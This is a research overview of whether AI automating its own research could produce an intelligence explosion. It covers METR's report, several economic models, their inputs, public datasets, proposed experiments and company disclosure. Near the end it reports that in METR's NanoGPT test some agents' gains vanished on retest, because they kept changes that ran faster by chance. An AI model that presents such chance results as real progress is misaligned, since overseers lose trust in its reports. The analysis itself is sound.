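The assessment is stronger evidence that AI will soon automate its own research than that an intelligence explosion will follow. Tom Davidson of Forethought draws this distinction in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), where he divides the feedback loop into three stages: more capable AI supplies more research labor, the labor increases total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI.

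Davidson thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed, since a moderate improvement in models brought a large increase in research labor. He updates less on the second stage. A twofold speedup without faster growth in compute contradicts the strictest views of compute bottlenecks, which predict that extra labor alone would achieve little. But compute could still limit progress later, and some algorithms may bring large gains only when training runs keep growing. He updates a little on the third stage because reinforcement learning made progress easier than past experience suggested. People who doubt that AI caused the acceleration should update more on this stage since, on their view, ordinary research must have produced progress more easily.

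Even if better AI speeds up research and that research produces better AI, the feedback can fade over time. If AI makes researchers ten times as productive and the uplift then stops rising, progress jumps and later slows as ideas get harder to find. If the uplift rises just fast enough to offset that difficulty, progress continues at a constant doubled pace. Anthropic's compute was growing throughout the period METR studied, so we can't tell from the doubling whether progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

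A second doubling of the pace would be fairly easy to see. At the current 29 AECI points a year, Anthropic's best model would gain about 15 points in six months, and at twice that pace it would gain 29. A 20% speedup would add only about three points, which could easily be noise. An acceleration as fast as in Cotra's extrapolation should therefore be visible in 2027, if the benchmarks can still measure it. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and Kinniment and colleagues report that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure in public models.

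Even a second doubling would be ambiguous evidence if compute kept growing. Better evidence would be a series of efficiency doublings at a fixed amount of compute, each faster than the last, with AI supplying the added research effort. Anthropic could test whether efficiency is doubling faster by retraining models of a fixed size with each new generation of its methods. The data closest to this test are Anthropic's internal estimates of algorithmic progress, which METR saw but could not publish.

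## Models that combine the measurements

Outside researchers don't have Anthropic's unpublished efficiency data, so they build models of AI research and use published measurements to calculate what would happen on a fixed stock of chips. The results vary, partly because the models use different inputs and partly because they represent research differently.

Tadepalli's model, from October 2026, combines time horizons, efficiency rates, staff growth and estimates of how well AI can replace people. It is the clearest attempt so far to use those numbers to give a yes-or-no answer about a fast takeoff.

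### Why an explosion needs two kinds of progress

Most earlier models treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

His model divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary. AI progress raises both the share of tasks AI can do at all (capability) and the amount of work a chip does on those tasks (efficiency). Doing the same task better counts as efficiency. Jones (2025) makes a similar division for research in general, in which the effect of AI depends on its share of the tasks, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are.

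Each kind of progress has its own ceiling:

research output ≤ human researchers ÷ (human-only share of tasks)^(1/(1−σ))

research output ≤ human researchers + the number of researchers that AI's work is worth

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, research output can rise at most 5.9-fold, even if AI costs nothing to run and people all move to the other half. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370-fold.

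Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to do the work of 1,000 more. However many tasks AI learns to do, the company's output can't exceed that of 2,000 people, because learning more tasks only divides the same chips among more tasks. Better efficiency raises this limit by letting the same chips do the work of more people. An explosion requires both limits to rise fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

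### Turning a time horizon into a share of research

Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizons to infer how fast the human-only share is shrinking. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. If each task is weighted by the hours it takes people, the human-only share is the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than the horizon.

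He also assumes that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which doubling the length always cuts the hours in longer tasks by the same fraction:

human-only share ∝ (time horizon)^(−k)

His estimate of k is 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon cuts the remaining human work by 60% (1 − 2^(−1.31) ≈ 0.60). If people still did half the work, one doubling would leave them with 20% of the total, two with 8% and three with 3%.

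The evidence for this step is weak. Tadepalli uses 96 METR tasks that people completed under timed conditions, but estimates k from only the 15 that took more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Starting the fit at one hour instead gives a k of 0.52, and AI would then take over only 30% of the remaining work with each doubling.

The assumption also fits badly with what companies report. Tasks of more than eight hours make up 37% of the hours in Tadepalli's sample, so under the assumption, a model with a horizon longer than eight hours should be able to do at least 63% of the work. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of at least 12 hours in February 2026, yet Anthropic estimated that Claude led less than 1% of its AI research and development that month. Tadepalli's calculation uses only the rate at which the human share shrinks, so it could still hold if the estimated size of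 that share is wrong. But Ord points out that even an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the benchmark. The human share could stop shrinking once the only work left is work that METR's tasks don't cover.

### Working out the two ratios

All the growth rates are in log points per year:

efficiency returns = efficiency growth ÷ growth of research effort = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

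capability returns = (k × software's share × horizon growth) ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort) = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

The efficiency ratio and the capability ratio must both be above 1 for an explosion. The efficiency ratio is r applied to inference. It divides a weighted average of four published rates by the growth of staff at leading AI companies. In the capability ratio, the 0.46 removes the part of horizon growth that came from more training compute.

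The capability condition is met by a wide margin. The ratio is still 1.4 with the lower k of 0.52, and it is also about 1.4 if σ is zero. It falls below 1, to 0.54, if k is 0.52 and σ is zero.

The efficiency condition is only narrowly met on this estimate. Efficiency has to improve 2.36-fold a year to match the growth of research effort, and it is estimated to improve 2.51-fold. Published estimates differ from one another by far more than this gap. If research effort includes experiment compute as well as staff, it grows by about 1.15 log points (3.2-fold) a year, and the efficiency ratio falls to 0.8, below the 1 needed to meet the condition.

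### What the simulation adds

To account for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%.

He warns against treating the 49% as the probability of an explosion. That figure depends on the ranges he chose to span the published evidence. The data are also noisy and describe past AI development. His finding that efficiency is the weaker of the two, which held in 80% of the draws, is more robust because it doesn't depend on exactly where either ratio falls relative to 1.

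The range for efficiency may be too narrow. In 95% of the draws, the rate was between 0.42 and 2.02 log points a year. That range excludes 0.09, one of the four rates Tadepalli averaged, which counts only innovations that help equally at every scale. It also excludes 2.3, the best guess for training in Epoch AI's newsletter. A rate of 0.09 would give an efficiency ratio of 0.1, and a rate of 2.3 would give 2.7.

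Tadepalli then calculated how much of the uncertainty about the outcome would disappear, on average, if someone learned the exact value of one input.

| Input | Share of the uncertainty it would remove |
|---|---|
| Efficiency growth | 45% |
| Growth of research effort | 11% |
| Distribution of task lengths (k) | 2% |
| Elasticity between tasks (σ) | 2% |
| Software's share of horizon growth | 1% |
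| Time-horizon growth | 0% |
| Everything except efficiency growth | 24% |

Knowing efficiency growth alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty, and knowing everything else would remove 24%. The remaining 31% depends on how the two combine. For example, an efficiency growth rate of 0.9 is enough if research effort grew by 0.8 but not if it grew by 1.0.

If the model is right, better efficiency data would greatly improve predictions of an explosion, but more precise time horizons would hardly improve them. However, the method can rank only the inputs in the model, which omits one of the most disputed inputs.

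### What the model leaves out

Tadepalli's model includes only the chips that run AI researchers. He acknowledges that it omits experiment compute, one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. If experiments have to grow along with frontier models, as in Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic estimate, progress could stall even if both ratios are above 1.

The measurements also come from different periods. The staff growth data mostly cover the years since late 2022, while the main efficiency rate covers April 2024 to November 2025. If companies hired more slowly in those later months than over the whole period, the efficiency ratio is too low.

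The model also omits any capability beyond doing tasks that people can do, which makes an explosion look less likely. If an AI chose research directions better than any person, the model would count it only as more efficient at that one task. Because the model always leaves some work to people, Tadepalli considers it unsuitable for studying full automation.

### Starting from full automation

Full automation is the starting point of Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden imagine a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, while its stock of chips stays the same. They then draw three main quantities at random:

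- The immediate speedup of software progress: 2-fold to 32-fold, with a median of 8
- The returns to research effort: 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2
- The room for efficiency to improve before it reaches a limit: 6 to 16 factors of ten

In "How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?", Tom Davidson and Tom Houlston estimate about a 60% chance that software alone would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress at least ten years into one. They put little faith in the exact numbers.

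The immediate speedup matters at least as much to this result as r does. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so three years of overall progress equals six years of software progress. If r were exactly 1, the median speedup would make software progress eight times as fast, and it would stay at that speed. A company would then get four years of overall progress in one year, which is above the three-year threshold.

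The evidence for that speedup is mostly opinion. In one survey, five researchers guessed that such a workforce would make overall progress 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. Their estimates for separate sources of improvement, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, implied a 14-fold speedup.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, relies less on r. According to Forethought, the group's forecast depends more on how long people would take to develop superhuman AI without AI's help. The group then estimates how much AI would speed up that work. Progress would be 5 times as fast with a "superhuman coder", which matches the best programmers but has weaker research taste, and 417 times as fast with an AI that also matched the best human researcher. A step that would take people ten years would take two years with the coder and about nine days with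 the researcher.

This forecast therefore depends heavily on the research judgment that Tadepalli's model mostly leaves out. Davidson and Houlden's model gives roughly a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the AI Futures Project's median scenario.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate whether today's AI already improves research enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. They multiply three quantities:

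feedback strength = returns to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per log point of efficiency

The model sets the returns to research at 1, because efficiency and research effort are both estimated to have tripled each year. Based on Epoch AI's data, each log point of efficiency adds an estimated 6.5 points to the ECI. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if the product of these two numbers and the proportional increase in research effort per ECI point were above 1. Each additional ECI point would therefore have to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

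Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable benefit. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If Anthropic's engineers have since become four times as productive, as they reported in a survey, each point raised their productivity by about 9% (ln 4 / 16), and the feedback strength would be about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and they note that labor is only part of research effort, so the true strength was probably lower.

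However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the last four would be worth 17% each, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the gain per point has been increasing, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. In a METR (2026) research note, two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

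This result is consistent with Tadepalli's finding that capability is growing fast enough. His conditions describe the long run, when AI does nearly all the tasks, and feedback that is too weak today can be strong enough by then.

AI's contribution to its own progress can also be strong enough to cause acceleration for a while and then fade. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves some algorithms much faster than others. Suppose training costs are split evenly between two processes and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cut the cost of that process to nothing, the total would fall only by half, and the acceleration would then end.

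An acceleration could also be narrow. AI might rapidly get better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, but improve more slowly at most other work. Algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate even though the wider economy hardly changed.

### Feedback through chips and money

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed stock of chips, but better AI also earns money that companies can spend on more chips. In the extended version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, the strengths of the loops add up. If the software loop has a strength of 0.56, loops through money would need to supply another 0.44 to bring the total to 1. Nobody has measured those loops well enough to tell whether they do.

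*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of feedback loops in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produced a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years.

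The result depends on how easily AI can make up for tasks that only people can do. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by the same researchers in World Commerce Review, puts the threshold for fully explosive growth at 13% of tasks automated. The researchers attribute this surprisingly low figure to a Cobb-Douglas function, which rules out bottlenecks between tasks. With bottlenecks, each additional AI worker contributes less, and growth slows unless AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Tadepalli's capability condition is much the same requirement.

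Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* roughly estimates that the software loop has about a 50% chance of being able to sustain an acceleration on its own, the chip technology loop 65% and the chip production loop 80%. Chip production is also the slowest of the three. Including hardware therefore makes an eventual acceleration more likely, but it doesn't make a takeoff within months much more likely.

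### How long each cycle takes

None of these thresholds depends on the generation time, though it matters a lot when a model predicts very fast progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that software efficiency has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speedup would make it double every 11 days. If every improvement had to wait for a three-month training run, each generation would need to be 256 times as efficient as the last to maintain that pace.

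Companies can avoid some of this delay by improving an existing AI model's tools or training it further. Davidson and Houlden also tried a version of their model in which companies use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs, and their overall conclusion held.

Ord argues that measuring returns over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion toward infinity, because that outcome depends on how the returns and the generation time change over the whole process. Values of r above 1 and a generation time that keeps getting shorter are both evidence for an explosion. He suggests requiring companies to report their generation times.

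He describes a plausible path in which growth speeds up as AI takes over research, then settles at a much faster exponential rate once cycles can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. A model of self-sustaining acceleration could fit the first part of this path but badly mispredict the rest. A takeoff could still be fast, though, because progress at ten times the old pace would bring a decade of advances every year.

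### Which disagreements come from data

Swapping inputs between models helps to separate differences in data from differences in structure. With Tadepalli's efficiency returns of 1.07, the threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' model would be 14% per ECI point instead of 15%. The two models therefore use similar values for this input.

A different efficiency rate would change both results. If efficiency improved 10-fold a year while research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, and the average gain of 9% would already exceed it. In Tadepalli's model, the same rate would raise the efficiency ratio to 2.7. Better data on efficiency could therefore settle much of the disagreement about whether an explosion is close.

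But it would not settle how much a large AI workforce could achieve with few experiments. Davidson and Houlden assume a 900-fold increase in labor. If compute supplies half of research effort, that increase raises research effort 30-fold with their Cobb-Douglas function, but only about 4.5-fold with an elasticity of 0.7. The elasticity can in principle be estimated from data, but the existing estimates conflict.

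The limits on working in parallel are even harder to determine from data. A formula with such a limit and one without it could fit all the historical data equally well but give very different predictions if the workforce suddenly grew 900-fold. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* concludes that automating research would probably produce an explosion even with such a limit.

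| Disagreement | Source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How fast efficiency improves | Data | Companies know their own rates, but public estimates differ more than tenfold |
| How much each better model helps research | Data | Public figures come mostly from staff estimates |
| Whether scarce experiments hold back research | Both | Models use different formulas, and the data support opposite values of σ |
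| How much superhuman judgment would help | Mostly structure | The AI Futures Project gives it a large effect, while Tadepalli counts it only as efficiency |
| How well a huge workforce can divide up research | Mostly structure | No research workforce has grown this quickly |
| How short a generation can become | Both | Most models treat feedback as continuous, and companies don't report generation times |

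## How outside researchers can check and extend the data

Much of the data and code behind the published estimates is free, so anyone with a spreadsheet can work on the disagreements that come from data. For example, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that Parker Whitfill found a bug in the code for Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress. The bug made little difference to the numbers, but newer data widened the 95% interval from 1.8–6.3-fold a year to 1.5–64-fold a year. The central estimate stayed at about 3-fold a year.

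### What anyone can download

| Material | Where to find it | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's databases | CSV and ZIP files on Epoch AI's website | Compute figures for most recent closed models, and for most training after the initial phase |
| METR's time-horizon data and code | GitHub | Measured human times for most long tasks |
| Code by Erdil and colleagues | GitHub, through a link in the paper | Detailed progress data for most fields, and a reliable measure of research effort |
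| Code by Tadepalli | A link on the paper's first page | Experiment compute, and inputs from matching periods |

Epoch AI's license lets anyone use and redistribute the data with credit, and a starter notebook shows how to load the table of models. Other files cover benchmark scores, chips and data centers. Two more give staff numbers at AI companies and the compute that five leading developers use. These two files approximate the inputs needed to estimate r, although the headcounts include people who do no research.

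The forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* reanalyzed Epoch AI's data and found that the compute needed to reach three of the capability levels it examined fell 16-fold to 26-fold a year. Its author acknowledges that the analysis leaves out closed models without good compute estimates, but expects this to make progress look slower than it was.

METR's data have gaps of a different kind. Most of METR's longer tasks come from a collection of 189, and Tadepalli notes that 79 of those have no successful human attempt. METR's tasks are also tidier than real work. METR checks each one for 16 features that make work messy. The average task has about 3 of them, and none has more than 8.

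Other groups can add their own tasks to METR's. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) combined 211 METR tasks with 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks. For each task, it compared the fewest tokens any AI agent needed to solve it with the time the task takes people. Tasks that take people longer needed more tokens, so a test with a fixed token limit can underestimate what AI can do on long tasks.

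The code by Erdil and colleagues is most useful to someone with better data on research effort. They suggest that any new measure of effort should at least predict progress better than a model in which effort has no effect, a test that many measures fail. Bloom and his co-authors had a related problem when they tried to include the falling price of light in their study of research productivity. They gave up because the price depended on research into generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they didn't know how to count it all.

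### Adding a missing model

The easiest contribution is a compute estimate for a model that Epoch AI has missed. It is best to search the full table first, because Epoch AI's interactive chart shows only models with a figure to plot. A model missing from the chart may still be in the table with its compute left blank.

Researchers should then save dated copies of the developer's paper and web pages, since companies sometimes change them. They should also record the source and exact wording for each number, and label each assumption.

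Suppose a company releases a mixture-of-experts model with 200 billion parameters, 30 billion of which are active for each token. The company says it trained the model on 12 trillion tokens, using 2,048 H100 chips for 40 days. Counting operations gives:

6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. With 86,400 seconds in a day and 40% utilization, the hardware estimate is:

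2,048 × 40 × 86,400 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The geometric mean is 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using both methods also helps catch mistakes. Someone who counted all 200 billion parameters would get 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice what those chips could do in 40 days at peak speed.

The contributor chooses an interval by varying whatever the company didn't disclose. Utilization between 30% and 50% gives 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the company might have used 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak speed, the upper end rises to 7.0 × 10²⁴. All these values are within a factor of 3 of the central estimate, so Epoch AI's "Confident" label fits.

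The last step is to email the estimate, the calculation and the sources to Epoch AI's data team, which also accepts corrections to existing entries.

### Rerunning a result with different inputs

One division is enough to check whether Tadepalli's efficiency condition holds. His baseline divides efficiency growth of 0.92 log points a year by research effort growth of 0.86. In the table, the research effort figure stays the same and the efficiency rate changes.

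| Efficiency growth (log points per year) | Doubling time | Reason for choosing it | Efficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 16 months | Slow case | 0.60 |
| 0.79 | 10.5 months | Equal weight for Tadepalli's four sources | 0.92 |
| 0.92 | 9 months | Tadepalli's baseline | 1.07 |
| 1.17 | 7 months | Only his source on inference | 1.36 |
| 1.85 | 4.5 months | Fast case | 2.15 |

In the slow case, doubling cumulative research effort makes AI only 1.5 times as efficient, so progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow. In the fast case, it makes AI 4.4 times as efficient, and progress would accelerate because the capability condition holds at Tadepalli's baseline. Both rates are within the range of his simulations.

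The baseline is so close to the threshold that the choice of weights can decide the outcome. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the inference estimate, because inference efficiency is what his model needs, and a sixth to each of the other three. That is reasonable, but weighting all four equally would push the ratio below 1.

Changing the measure of research effort can change the ratio even more. Tadepalli uses staff growth at leading AI companies, but he also reports that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow only about 23% a year, or 0.21 log points. Dividing by 0.21 instead would raise the ratio to 4.4.

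A better-matched dataset would track efficiency and research effort at the same companies over the same months. For efficiency, it would record how many operations AI models of several sizes need to reach each of several fixed scores on research tasks, rather than prices, which also reflect profit margins. For effort, it would count research staff separately and include the compute used for experiments and for AI agents that do research.

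Companies could also work out the growth of research effort from their accounts:

growth of research effort = growth of R&D spending − growth of input prices

Cunningham and colleagues, who derive this formula, say that no existing price index fits AI research, because compute prices fall rapidly while wages don't. They also cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI agents now do a significant part of the research, total research effort is growing faster than staff numbers, and dividing by staff growth makes returns look too high.

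### Experiments on data, compute and labor

Reanalysis can't separate causes that have always changed together. Ho and Whitfill (2025) therefore argue that experiments are now the best way to learn more, and propose three. They give no budgets, so the costs in the table are rough calculations that assume $2.50 an hour for an H100 at 40% utilization and $150 an hour for a researcher.

| Experiment | Rough cost | What it would help to settle |
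|---|---|---|
| Train old and new algorithms on old and new datasets | $180 per run at 10²⁰ FLOP, $18,000 at 10²² | How much software progress comes from better data |
| Test the same innovations at larger and larger scales | The same at those sizes, $180 million per run at 10²⁶ FLOP | Whether small experiments predict large-scale results |
| Give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets | $480,000 in labor for 40 people over two weeks, plus compute | How well researchers can make do with fewer experiments |

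The experiment on data requires training models with each of the four combinations of old or new algorithms and old or new datasets. If new data alone cut the compute needed 10-fold and new algorithms alone cut it 3-fold, data would account for about two thirds of the gain on a log scale. Training with both the new data and the new algorithms would show whether the two gains multiply. Ho and Whitfill think a large contribution from data could make an explosion less likely, but they note that AI could also improve data, for example by filtering it or writing new training problems.

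Gundlach and colleagues have run a small version of the scaling experiment by comparing LSTMs with transformers. They used small models because they had little compute, according to Epoch AI, so a modest grant could extend the work considerably. But tests at frontier scale would cost around $180 million a run, which only a few companies could afford.

Randomly assigning compute budgets would provide the most direct evidence on compute bottlenecks. In August 2025, Whitfill and Wu announced that they planned randomized trials to measure σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor. A September 2026 paper they co-wrote with Cunningham and colleagues still listed such an experiment among the data AI companies could provide. It cited only their earlier, inconclusive regressions.

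Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper versions. A company could use AI agents in place of human researchers, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But doubling is too small a change to reveal much. Suppose compute and labor each supply half of research effort, and progress is proportional to effort. Doubling the researchers would then speed up progress 1.33-fold if σ is 0.5, 1.41-fold if it is 1 and 1.46-fold if it is 2, and no manager can guess precisely enough to tell these apart. With ten times the researchers, the answers would be 1.8-fold, 3.2-fold and 4.3-fold. Managers have less experience of such a large change, but their answers could at least distinguish the cases.

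*TasteVal* (2026) tested whether an AI agent doing research achieves more when it thinks more. It ran Claude Opus 5.0 at three levels of reasoning effort, plus a setting that made the model keep working while it waited for experiments. The model found larger efficiency gains when it used more tokens. This suggests that more thinking can get more out of experiments, but measuring σ would also require varying the experiment budget independently.

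METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) compared what people and agents achieve for the same money in the NanoGPT speedrun. METR estimated, partly from interviews with two prolific contributors, that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. The best agents made real improvements, but people achieved more for the same money once the budget passed a threshold of at most about $3,000. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs. METR thinks the agents ran many of them wastefully, so a better setup could reduce compute costs.

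### Making a dataset that others can trust

Researchers building a new dataset need to define each quantity in a codebook before collecting figures. The 300-fold disagreement about AlphaGo Zero may have come from not defining whether training compute includes simulated games. The codebook should also include rules for hard cases, such as a small model that learned from a larger one.

Every value should have its own source, with a saved copy, so that a reader can trace it without asking the maintainers. Two people should then enter the same records independently and compare results before correcting anything. Their disagreements show how much depends on judgment. Their agreement does not prove a value correct, because both may have relied on the same mistaken press report.

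When companies disclose true values, outside researchers can check the 90% intervals against them. About nine in ten values should fall inside. If five or more of 20 disclosed values fell outside, the intervals would probably be too narrow, since that many misses would occur only about 4% of the time if the intervals were accurate and their errors independent.

Maintainers should give each release a version number and keep the old releases. Epoch AI updates its table of models daily, so someone who downloads it a month after reading an analysis may not get the same trend as the analysis did. Researchers should publish the copy of the table they used along with their code.

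A dataset that tracks records also needs repeat measurements. In METR's NanoGPT experiment, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their final programs. The agents had tried many small changes and kept the ones that ran faster by chance.

Researchers should record their predictions before the data arrive. For a claim about takeoff, they could name the efficiency series, the period and the result that would change their minds. Otherwise they can too easily choose the starting model or the date of a trend break after seeing which choice produces an acceleration.

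### Getting data that only companies hold

Cunningham and colleagues name three things they most want from AI companies:

- How fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the company
- How R&D spending divides among staff, data, experiments and the running of AI for research
- How much AI contributes to research, such as its share of technical advances

They found no public data at all on how much companies spend running AI for research.

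The quickest way to get such data is for companies to release it voluntarily. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) says companies published a lot of useful information in the first half of 2026, including Anthropic's figures on code and experiments. But companies can choose flattering measures, change definitions or stop publishing.

Evaluators inside a company can check its claims against the original records and ask for data it would never publish. They are the best available check on whether a company is reporting honestly. If the evaluators can't show their evidence, the public still has to trust their judgment, as happened with METR's redacted findings at Anthropic.

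A law requiring companies to report could make them all use the same definitions and penalize false figures. It would take longer to set up, and regulators might have to keep the data secret. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training compute for regulators. This requirement doesn't cover the compute a company uses for failed experiments or for AI researchers, so it would reveal little about a software-driven explosion.

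The most practical option for now is for companies to publish a few growth rates and let inside evaluators confirm them. A yearly rate of efficiency growth shows competitors how fast a company is improving but not how it does so. To update Tadepalli's efficiency ratio, a company would need to publish only the growth of inference efficiency at a fixed level of performance and the growth of research effort over the same period.
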